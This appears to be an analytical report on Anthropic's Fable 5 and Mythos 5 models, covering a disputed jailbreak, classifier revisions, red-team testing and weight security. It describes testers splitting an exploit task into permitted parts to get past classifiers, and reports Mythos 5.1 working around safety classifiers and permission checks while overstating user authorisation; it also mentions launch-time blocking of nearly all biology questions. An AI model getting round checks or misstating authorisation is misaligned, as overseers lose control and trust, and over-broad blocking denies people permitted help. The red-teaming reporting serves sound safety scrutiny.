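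The government took the report more seriously. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the government imposed the controls, according to the headline of a Tom's Hardware report cited in the blog post *Fable 5 is back* (2026). But in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said company officials had told the administration that the jailbreak was relatively simple, that other models could do the same, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. The two accounts may describe the same conversations, since an official who wanted a fix could have taken Anthropic's argument that nothing was broken as a refusal.

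By late June the government's tone had changed. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the negotiations had brought "significant progress" and that Anthropic was committed to working with the government on security assessments. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that CAISI's researchers agree the old and new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong".

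Amazon's view is harder to establish, because most public descriptions of its report come from Anthropic and the press. Anthropic says Amazon helped review the evidence and is helping draft the severity scale for jailbreaks. This suggests the companies are cooperating, but not that they agree about how serious the bypass was.

Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who read it and told Axios that the official reaction seemed "way out of line" with the researchers' findings. This is the closest thing to an outside assessment of the report's contents, although Anthropic chose to show it to Moussouris.

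The comparison with weaker models supports Anthropic's position on the harm done, because attackers gained little from Fable 5's demonstration if Haiku 4.5 could write the same one. But the comparison comes from Anthropic's own tests and covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained. To find the limits of the technique, someone would have to use it on tasks that only Mythos 5 can complete, such as the Firefox exploits that Opus 4.8 usually fails to produce. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but does not describe a test of this kind.

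The claim about the margin is also less certain for the exploit code than for the vulnerabilities. In its published categories, Anthropic rates finding vulnerabilities as low-risk if other models can find them, but rates writing exploits as high-risk, which places it beyond the margin. In September the company refined this distinction, allowing inputs that only demonstrate a vulnerability but not working exploits. Whether Amazon's example was such a demonstration or a working exploit is not public.

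The disagreement lasted partly because there was no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, which Anthropic's proposed scale is meant to provide. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. *Fable 5 is back* welcomes the model's return but notes that the government now has a lasting role in how Anthropic builds its models.

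### Changes from August to November

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the range of affected questions as "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic's reason was that harmful and useful biology can look the same. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the germ that the vaccine protects against. Anthropic could either release the model with a crude filter or delay it by weeks or months to build a better one.

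Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced the better filter on 7 August. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could ask about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Claude Opus 5.

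Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no detection rates from before and after the change. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the improvement came entirely from a better filter or partly from a more lenient one.

Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September with changed cyber rules. According to Anthropic's system card, anyone may now use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The model still blocks such searches in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. If the Amazon researchers were working with source code, the September rules would have allowed most of what their bypass obtained in June. This fits Anthropic's view that those results were low-risk, although Anthropic set the rules itself.

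The new filters block significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic nevertheless describes the safety margin as wider, because the model is more capable. Anthropic defines a false positive here as a use blocked by the classifier unintentionally, so harmless requests that the classifier blocks on purpose may not count.

The underlying model had become more dangerous without its filters. Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 98% of attempts on the Firefox test, up from 88.4%. Its safety training had also become slightly less reliable on ordinary harmful requests. Without a system prompt, it responded harmlessly to 94.7% of them, compared with 96.9% for Fable 5. With the system prompt Anthropic uses in its own app, both models scored 99.5%. The prompt made up for the weaker training, but developers who build products on the model have to supply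 their own equivalent.

External testers found that the cyber filters held up well against direct requests. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, but never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers split a task into parts that Anthropic's rules allow, and in four of those sessions they got a working exploit by using a weaker model for the critical steps. The classifiers had no single harmful exchange to detect. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help, but does not report testing this.

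During internal use, monitoring also caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The filters were not designed to look for this behaviour, which occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The two still differ only in their safeguards, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos through its recently expanded verification programmes. Access control therefore now handles some decisions that the classifiers could not make well.

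### Protecting the weights

All of these layers depend on Anthropic keeping control of the weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so anyone who stole them would have the full model, with its safety training but no classifier, fallback or account check.

In the June system card, Anthropic acknowledged that a determined, well-resourced state might have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. The company kept its existing ASL-3 security controls and said protections against this threat were still in development. It did not think such states were prioritising this theft. The strength of the classifiers is therefore a poor guide to the risk from the most capable attackers.

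Much less is public about integrity, meaning whether anyone could alter the weights unnoticed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists weight security among the company's internal controls, along with isolated test environments and reviews of code changes. There seems to be no public description of Anthropic checking a signature or digest before it loads Fable 5. Customers could not check the weights themselves because they never receive the files.

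A signature would not reveal a backdoor from poisoned training data. Anthropic says it has seen no successful attack of this kind on its models, but that it is difficult to rule one out completely. Anthropic is least confident about government use, where it sees little of how people use the model and cannot easily recreate realistic conditions for testing.
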